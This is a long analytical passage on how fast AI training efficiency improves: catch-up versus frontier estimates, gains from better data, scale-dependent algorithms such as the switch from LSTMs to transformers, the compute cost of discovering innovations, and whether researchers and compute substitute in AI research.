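The estimate is sensitive to *k*. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold annual gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Including confidence intervals, the estimates range from a factor of 1 (no gain) to 50 per year. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs. Comparing models within families removes one source of confusion between the effects of compute and algorithms, but the result then depends on 12 models from one company.

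### Matching the best models and improving on them

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models, given the compute their developers have. Catch-up progress is easy to observe by checking whether later models match earlier ones with less compute. Observing frontier progress directly would require training an old method at today's scale, which nobody has a reason to pay for, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

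The highest prominent estimate, which covers only catch-up, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten benchmarks into an index. For each of a series of scores, it selects the first model to reach that score and every later model that did so with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the annual reduction in compute.

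The median saving for models released between 2023 and 2025 was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the paper's title. Individual estimates ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba support the general finding. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

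Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers can learn from existing models. They know that a capability is possible and sometimes how others achieved it. They can also use distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capability of Google's BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can let others copy its result with less compute, but it doesn't help a developer get a better model from the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

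MIRI's post argues that a measure of catch-up should include distillation, because developers will use existing models to train new ones unless someone prevents them. That is reasonable for estimating how soon others can reach a known capability. But using the same figure to calculate the leading developer's effective compute would overstate that developer's progress.

Several other things raise measured catch-up without a matching improvement in training methods:

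- Developers have learned to train on material that resembles the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text. Scores then rise faster than usefulness on other tasks.
- The index includes recent kinds of task, such as operating software tools, that developers in 2023 hardly trained for.
- The analysis scores reasoning models at their highest effort but counts only training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs more to run than the larger model it beat, because it writes much longer answers.

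The slopes also overstate how fast algorithms improve when the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, but training had not become ten times more efficient in a week. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, in which OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply that the compute needed falls about 240 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

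A reader of MIRI's post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Without them the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the reader withdrew the claim but still thought the method overstates catch-up. MIRI predicted that by September 2026 a developer could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released a year earlier, with about a twentieth of its training compute. The reader predicted about a thirteenth. MIRI's overall estimate for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

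### Gains from better data

Even the mid-range estimates seem too large for algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make V3's training about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Both are transformers, and Epoch AI doubts that their design differences could account for a gain that large. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that it is misleading to call all improvement not explained by compute "algorithmic progress". He attributes most of it to better data, as developers replaced raw web pages with filtered text and with text that other models generated for specific tasks.

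In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two, including 2019 recipes with 2025 text and the reverse. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts would not be comparable.

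At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 (1.51-fold a year), and six years of better recipes gave 3.7 (1.24-fold a year). Together they gave about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. As in the earlier retraining experiments, the improvements partly substitute for one another.

The largest runs in this experiment used about 300,000 times less compute than DeepSeek's V3, and Patel and Han warn against applying the 12-to-3.7 split to the frontier. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so filtering helps them most. A very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with repeated passes over a small, clean collection. Much research on model design has kept large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments don't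 measure. The results also depend on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks tested ordinary English prose.

If better data accounts for much of the gain, efficiency doesn't spread the way a published idea does. The datasets in the experiment are free to download, so small developers could have benefited as much as large ones. But most of these datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selection can improve a fixed archive only so far. Further gains are likely to come from expert-written text, practice problems for reinforcement learning, and synthetic text. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data.

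Synthetic text also takes compute to produce, often on a larger model, and the usual estimates of training compute leave that compute out. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP generating text that cuts a training run from 2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The published figures would show a twofold gain in efficiency, although total compute had not changed. The developer would save compute only by using the same text to train more models.

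### Reasoning training and the range of estimates

Most of these estimates largely miss the gains from post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. In the best-known attempt to measure these gains, Ho and Berg (2025) compared early reasoning models with conventional ones on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Epoch AI summarises their result as a roughly tenfold gain, consistent with the saving in pre-training compute that helps explain GPT-5's smaller training run. That gain came from one new technique and doesn't show how often similar ones will arrive. It also applies to subjects with checkable answers, where longer reasoning helps most.

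Some estimates agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a study that inferred about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models. Both are near Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues' figure is based on pre-training losses, Amodei's is an executive's judgement, and the third is based on inference prices.

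Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay and co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 studies, now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. The evidence supports a gain of several-fold a year better than any single number. The higher estimates are more relevant to a developer trying to copy last year's model, while the estimates of three- to sixfold are a better guide for one trying to build next year's best model. Whitfill's objection means even those lower estimates could be too high.

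| Estimate | What it measures | Central figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Compute to match AlexNet at classifying images, 2012–2019, by retraining | 1.7× a year | Depends on the target chosen |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023, after subtracting the effect of scale | About 3× a year | 1.8× to 6.3×; 1.5× to 64× on updated data |
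| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given benchmark capability, from the most capable models, excluding known distilled ones | About 6× a year | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI (2025) | Catch-up: least training compute to reach a score that an earlier model had reached, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) a year | 2× to 200× around an overall estimate of 20× |
| Patel and Han (2026) | Joint gain from public recipes and data, 2019–2025, in small retrained models | 1.57× a year | 1.49× to 1.65×, at small scale only |
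| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement of all training, including post-training | About 10× a year | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and Berg (2025) | Gain from early reasoning training on science and mathematics benchmarks | About 10×, once | Varies by benchmark |

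## Why large training runs can gain more from a new algorithm

Nearly all of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues warned in their 2025 benchmark study that this may be wrong. The compute needed for a given capability could be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too few models to check. If savings grow with scale, the same published method saves a larger proportion of compute for a developer with a large budget than for one with a small budget.

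The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT. The team investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023. Much of its answer concerns the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary of what came before. A transformer lets each token draw directly on the earlier tokens in the passage instead of relying on a summary.

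### Small savings from separate improvements

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They swapped one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
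|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each attention step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a stable size | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | Decides how each training step changes the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | Transforms the signal within each layer | 1.17 |
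| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | A simpler way to normalise | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how the step size changes during training | Under 1.05 |

The gains also overlapped. Reverting four components together (activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule) would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55 if the separate gains multiplied, but the actual factor was only 1.33. With the switch from LSTMs included, the combined gain was the factor of 7.9 mentioned earlier, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7. The researchers suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did in the model it was designed for, so replacing components one at a time exaggerates the importance of each. These figures are noisy. When the researchers used individual training curves instead of lines fitted to many runs, the 1.33 became 2.7 and the 7.9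 became 5.9.

Some advances are hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from other work: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Why different exponents make the gain grow

To test whether larger runs could explain the shortfall, the team trained modern transformers, "retro" transformers with the four older components, and LSTMs. The transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The team trained them all on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

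For each design, the team subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 from the best results and fitted a power law to the remainder. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro ones and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows.

Suppose that an old method and a new one have these exponents and reach the same reducible loss at some compute *C*₀. Taking that loss as 1, their scaling laws are:

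old method: *L* = (*C*/*C*₀)^(−0.067)

new method: *L* = (*C*/*C*₀)^(−0.093)

To match the new method at compute *C*, the old one needs *C*₀ · (*C*/*C*₀)^(0.093/0.067). Dividing this by *C* gives a compute-equivalent gain of about (*C*/*C*₀)^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. At a thousand times *C*₀, the new method is 15 times as efficient as the old one, and at a million times it is more than 200 times as efficient, even though neither method has changed. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

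The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers show this growth. To reach a total loss of 5.3, a transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP and an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, a transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and an LSTM needs 29 times as much. The team extrapolates to a 77-fold gain at the compute developers were using in 2017. The gain from retro to modern transformers would grow only about 1.1-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, and the team treats it as constant.

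Switching from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's also saves more at larger scales, but for a different reason. Under Kaplan's advice, the amount of text grows too slowly, so limited data accounts for a growing share of the loss. The team calculated the saving without training any models, by putting the model sizes and amounts of text that Kaplan's team recommended into Chinchilla's formula for loss. By this calculation, the two recommendations are about equally efficient at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but Chinchilla's is 1.8 times as efficient at 10²¹ and about 7 times as efficient at 10²³. How much developers actually saved is less certain, because nobody knows how closely many of them had followed Kaplan's advice.

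### Adding up the total

The team extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Gains treated as equal at every scale, mainly mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
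| All of these multiplied together | 3,360× | 100% |
| Remaining gap to 22,000× | 6.5× | |

A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement it expects from chips over ten years of Moore's law. Ho and colleagues, whose model assumed a constant gain, had credited the transformer with about 20 per cent of all algorithmic progress. They warned that this estimate would be too low if the transformer had also made extra compute worth using.

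The total of 3,360 depends on extending lines far beyond the experiments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the 2023 figure is about 65,000 times higher. When the researchers made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, they got totals from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, so the remaining 6.5-fold gap isn't good evidence that anything is missing.

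The team's total has also changed between versions. The ICML 2026 conference listing for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives 6,930. An earlier version seemed to explain almost all of the 22,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* called this puzzling because the team had left out known advances, such as methods for handling long texts. The current total is low enough for those advances to explain part of the 22,000. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, and that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

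### Progress measured against different baselines

When a gain depends on scale, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers use as the baseline. The MIT team imagines a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts designs, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases. But they are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so measured against that baseline there is no progress.

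Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with dense transformers shows whether a developer's methods are improving on the ones it already uses. A steady trend measured against LSTMs could continue for years without any new inventions. In that case, a developer who planned on threefold annual gains in addition to growing compute would count part of the benefit of scale twice.

The finding of zero progress against dense transformers depends on the team's assumption that mixture-of-experts designs give the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes this, citing one paper that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both papers found that the gain increases with compute. If it does, the imagined series would show some progress against dense transformers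 too. Replacing the team's twofold gain with the sevenfold one would also raise its total from 3,360 to about 11,800, though the ablations are a reason to be wary of multiplying gains measured separately.

### How well the difference in exponents holds up

Other studies partly support this. Droppo and Elibol (2021), cited in the MIT paper, found that transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and describes methods that help little or even do harm until developers scale them up. But Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), also cited in the MIT paper, found that changing a network's design hardly altered its scaling exponent.

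The LSTM results are the weakest part of the comparison. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers but very little time doing the same for LSTMs, and the MIT team acknowledges that better tuning at every size might narrow the difference. The team's LSTMs had one layer, which performed better than two throughout the experiments. The extrapolation to 2023 assumes that one layer would still be best in a network thousands of times larger, which those experiments can't show.

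A modern version of the LSTM, called the xLSTM, does much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares it with transformers using compute budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well above those in the MIT experiments. Across a wide range of ratios of text to parameters, the exponent was 0.047 to 0.050 for transformers and 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTMs. These numbers are hard to compare with the MIT team's because the data and fitting methods differ, but the two designs clearly scale in nearly the same way. Networks that read text in sequence therefore don't have to scale badly. The large difference in exponents that the MIT team found may be specific to the LSTMs researchers used before 2017. That would be enough to support the team's account of past progress, but it would be weaker evidence for a general rule about new designs.

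Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study that produced the 22,000-fold figure, mostly accepts the argument. Writing for Epoch AI, he says scale dependence is an important part of the explanation for the measured gains, but he objects to relying heavily on one paper and to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The strength of the effect might itself change with scale. He also notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

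The MIT team didn't test data or reinforcement learning, and its account stops at 2023. Gains from data may shrink as runs grow. Forethought cites a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small runs and that a developer with enough compute should not filter at all. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* similarly warns that small models benefit most from carefully selected text.

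Reinforcement learning, the technique that has contributed most to recent models, probably helps larger developers more than smaller ones. It does little for a model that almost always fails, because there are too few successes to learn from. Forethought reports that small models also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones do. It considers this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

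### Whether large developers gain more

The MIT team concludes that developers with large computing budgets have benefited more from new algorithms than small ones. Its fitted curves can be used to test this on two imaginary developers, one with 10²⁰ FLOP and the other with a hundred times as much, who both switch from LSTMs to transformers:

| | Smaller developer (10²⁰ FLOP) | Larger developer (10²² FLOP) |
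|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss with an LSTM | 1.81 | 1.33 |
| Reducible loss with a transformer | 1.19 | 0.78 |
| Fall in loss | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Fall as a percentage | 34% | 42% |

The larger developer's compute-equivalent gain is about six times the smaller one's, and its reducible loss falls by a larger percentage. But the smaller developer's loss falls by more in absolute terms, because it started with more reducible loss. The switch therefore slightly narrows the capability gap between them if capability follows loss, but widens it if capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, as the benchmark index roughly does.

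The size of the gap between the two developers also depends on the baseline. Measured in LSTM compute, the switch to transformers widens it from 100-fold to about 600-fold. Measured in transformer compute, it is 100-fold before and after. The switch does make having a hundred times as much compute more valuable. The larger developer's reducible loss was 27 per cent below its rival's with LSTMs, and is 35 per cent below with transformers. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the sixfold difference in compute-equivalent gains suggests. It also arises only once, because after both developers have switched, they are on the same curve until someone finds another method that changes its slope.

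The contrast between a 20-fold gain and one in the thousands is also a poor guide to competition between AI companies, because the 20-fold figure applies to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3, supposedly a small-budget success, with roughly 300 million times as much compute. At that scale, DeepSeek had most of the benefit of the transformer. A rival with ten times DeepSeek's compute would gain about 2.4 times more from switching to the transformer, if the MIT exponents held that far. The team's conclusion is more plausible for academic researchers and hobbyists, who train with much less compute.

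### What would happen if compute stopped growing

If most past gains depended on scale, algorithms would have improved much more slowly without growing budgets. Forethought calculated the difference using an earlier version of the MIT results. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

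Whether gains depend on scale matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. One draft international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms that could undermine the cap. Forethought argues that if gains depend on scale, the cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

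Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine the same possibility in a paper on whether AI could accelerate its own development. The usual model makes capability the product of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training compute, *T*:

capability = *A* · *T*

In this model, better algorithms can raise capability without limit even if compute never grows. As an extreme alternative, they suggest:

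capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

Under this rule, better algorithms help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. With 100 units of compute, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more compute. If a developer stopped buying chips, its models would eventually stop improving, however good its researchers were.

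Cunningham and colleagues say the MIT results show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, but experiments on models with under 30 million parameters can't establish that conclusively. They also offer another explanation for the results. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing every year, which gave them good reason to look for such methods and little reason to perfect small runs. If compute were fixed for a long time, researchers would have the opposite incentive and might find algorithms that kept making better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past gains would then be a poor guide to progress under a cap, and the doubling time could be shorter than the 13 months Forethought estimates.

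The history of Chinchilla supports this explanation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Kaplan's advice went uncorrected until 2022 partly because the mistake made little difference before runs became huge, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. The transformer fits the explanation less well. It was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest comparisons, so its advantage didn't depend on anyone planning to scale it up.

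The experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* are the closest available evidence on progress with fixed compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, public recipes and datasets improved efficiency about 15-fold in six years, so progress at a fixed scale was slower than the headline estimates but didn't stop. Their creators mostly weren't trying to get the best results from such small runs, and researchers who focused on small runs might have achieved more.

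## How much compute it takes to find better algorithms

Researchers need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to use them. They can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a language model will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and some of the most valuable gains appear only at large scale. If finding good methods takes large experiments, algorithmic efficiency depends partly on compute, and a developer with few chips will discover fewer of these methods.

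### From small runs to the final run

Developers usually start with small models because these take less compute to train, which lets them test many ideas. They train each variant at several sizes, fit a scaling law to the results and check whether its advantage over the existing method grows or disappears as compute increases. They then test the best changes together, because the separate gains often overlap, and repeat the comparison in larger runs. These experiments are often called "derisking runs" because they expose problems before the developer commits to the final run.

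Suppose, as an invented example, that the final training run will use 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers first test 100 ideas at 10²¹ FLOP each, which takes 10²³ FLOP in total. They then test the best 20 at 10²² each (2 × 10²³ in total) and the best five at 10²³ each (5 × 10²³), and finally do two trial runs of the whole recipe at 10²⁴ each (2 × 10²⁴). The search uses 28 per cent as much compute as the final run, and the two trial runs account for most of it. If researchers could trust the results at 10²² FLOP and stop there, the search would use only 3 per cent as much.

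How much compute the research takes therefore depends heavily on how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Kaplan's advice on model size, which came from small models, shows the risk of extrapolating too far.

### What published innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 improvements to pre-training. Barnett, who works at MIRI, chose methods that Meta and DeepSeek had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models those two build on. For each method, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s); one H100 provides about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

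| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Chip speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Lets each token draw on earlier ones | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Simplifies normalisation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needed for training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
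| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less traffic to and from memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

These are tiny amounts compared with a modern training run. At 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the rate for DeepSeek's V3 run, the transformer experiments would cost about $80 and the FlashAttention experiments about $1,200. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, a method for coordinating hundreds of chips has to run on hundreds of chips.

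Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. They could have developed about half under a cap set at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with only eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries. But he didn't weight the innovations by how much compute they save, so the ones that needed more compute than the caps allow could account for most of the savings.

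The compute used to develop each innovation is also growing. It rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took negligible compute, while chips' operations per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of V3's training run, and around 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress.

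Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished preliminary work and most of the later research that confirmed each method at larger scale. They also exclude post-training and anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. He calls them a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, though not on what they needed, since researchers with less compute would have used less. The study is good evidence that a small team can demonstrate a useful idea with little compute, but much weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to find out which of many ideas will work in a frontier model.

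### Research's share of compute spending

Companies' budgets include spending on failures that published papers omit. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

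The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The highest values give a cost of about $1.2 billion, which would still be less than a quarter of the research and development total.

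Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this was true of both companies. The figures give only weak support to the theory that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Denain and Wu also caution that these are shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

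The newest figures come from Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That was up from about 52 per cent a year earlier, even though revenue had grown 14-fold. The filing doesn't separate experiments from final training runs.

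| Developer and period | Compute for research and development | Share of that spent on final runs | Compute for serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Not compared |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Not compared |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI, from press reports) | $4.1 billion | Unknown | $2.7 billion |
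| Anthropic, January to June 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | Unknown | At most $3.0 billion |

Developers' large research budgets show that they consider experiments worth paying for, but not how much slower progress would be without those experiments. That depends on whether researchers could make up for the missing compute.

### Researchers and compute as substitutes

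Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a production process with two inputs, research compute *K* and researchers *L*. The yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency *A* is

yearly improvement in *A* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

Here θ is a constant and φ measures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The function *F* combines the two inputs into research effort:

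*F* = [γ · *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Above one, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can compensate for a shortage of one with more of the other. Below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the whole process. At exactly one, the formula becomes *K*^γ · *L*^(1−γ).

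The difference is small at first and then enormous. The table holds compute fixed, gives the two inputs equal weight and shows research effort as the number of researchers grows:

| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100× | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000× | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

Adding researchers can at most double the research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but can increase it without limit if the elasticity is 2.

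OpenAI's 2024 budget gives a rough starting point for estimating how much researchers and compute each add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a company divides its spending efficiently, each input's share of the budget, as a fraction, equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI's whole research and development budget was $7.81 billion in 2024. If about $5 billion of that was compute, salaries and everything else made up at most 36 per cent. One per cent more researchers would then have raised research effort by about a third of a per cent, and 1 per cent more compute would have raised it by nearly twice as much. These estimates apply only to small changes, and the effect of a thousandfold increase in researchers depends on σ.

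### Why the two estimates disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on wages, headcounts, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that companies gave each researcher more compute as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

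In a different version of the model, the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its frontier models. That number is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory doesn't allow negative values. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

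The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose wages double and the price of an operation halves, so researchers become four times as expensive relative to compute. If the company then gives each researcher ten times as much compute, the implied elasticity is about 1.7. Now suppose frontier runs have also grown tenfold. An experiment near that scale takes ten times the operations at half the price, so it costs five times as much, or 2.5 times as much relative to wages. Each researcher can run the same number of these experiments as before. The company has not substituted researchers for experiments despite the change in relative prices, so the implied elasticity is zero.

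The choice between the versions depends on whether researchers must keep enlarging their experiments as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine this from their data, mainly because they had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates wouldn't change. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio fixes the number of experiments in advance. The regression behind that estimate therefore measures only whether headcount responded to wages at a given level of training compute.

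The estimate of 2.58 may reflect a shared trend, because wages, compute per researcher and the size of training runs all rose over the decade. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. They still describe their robustness results as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign researchers and compute to teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

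### When AI systems do the research

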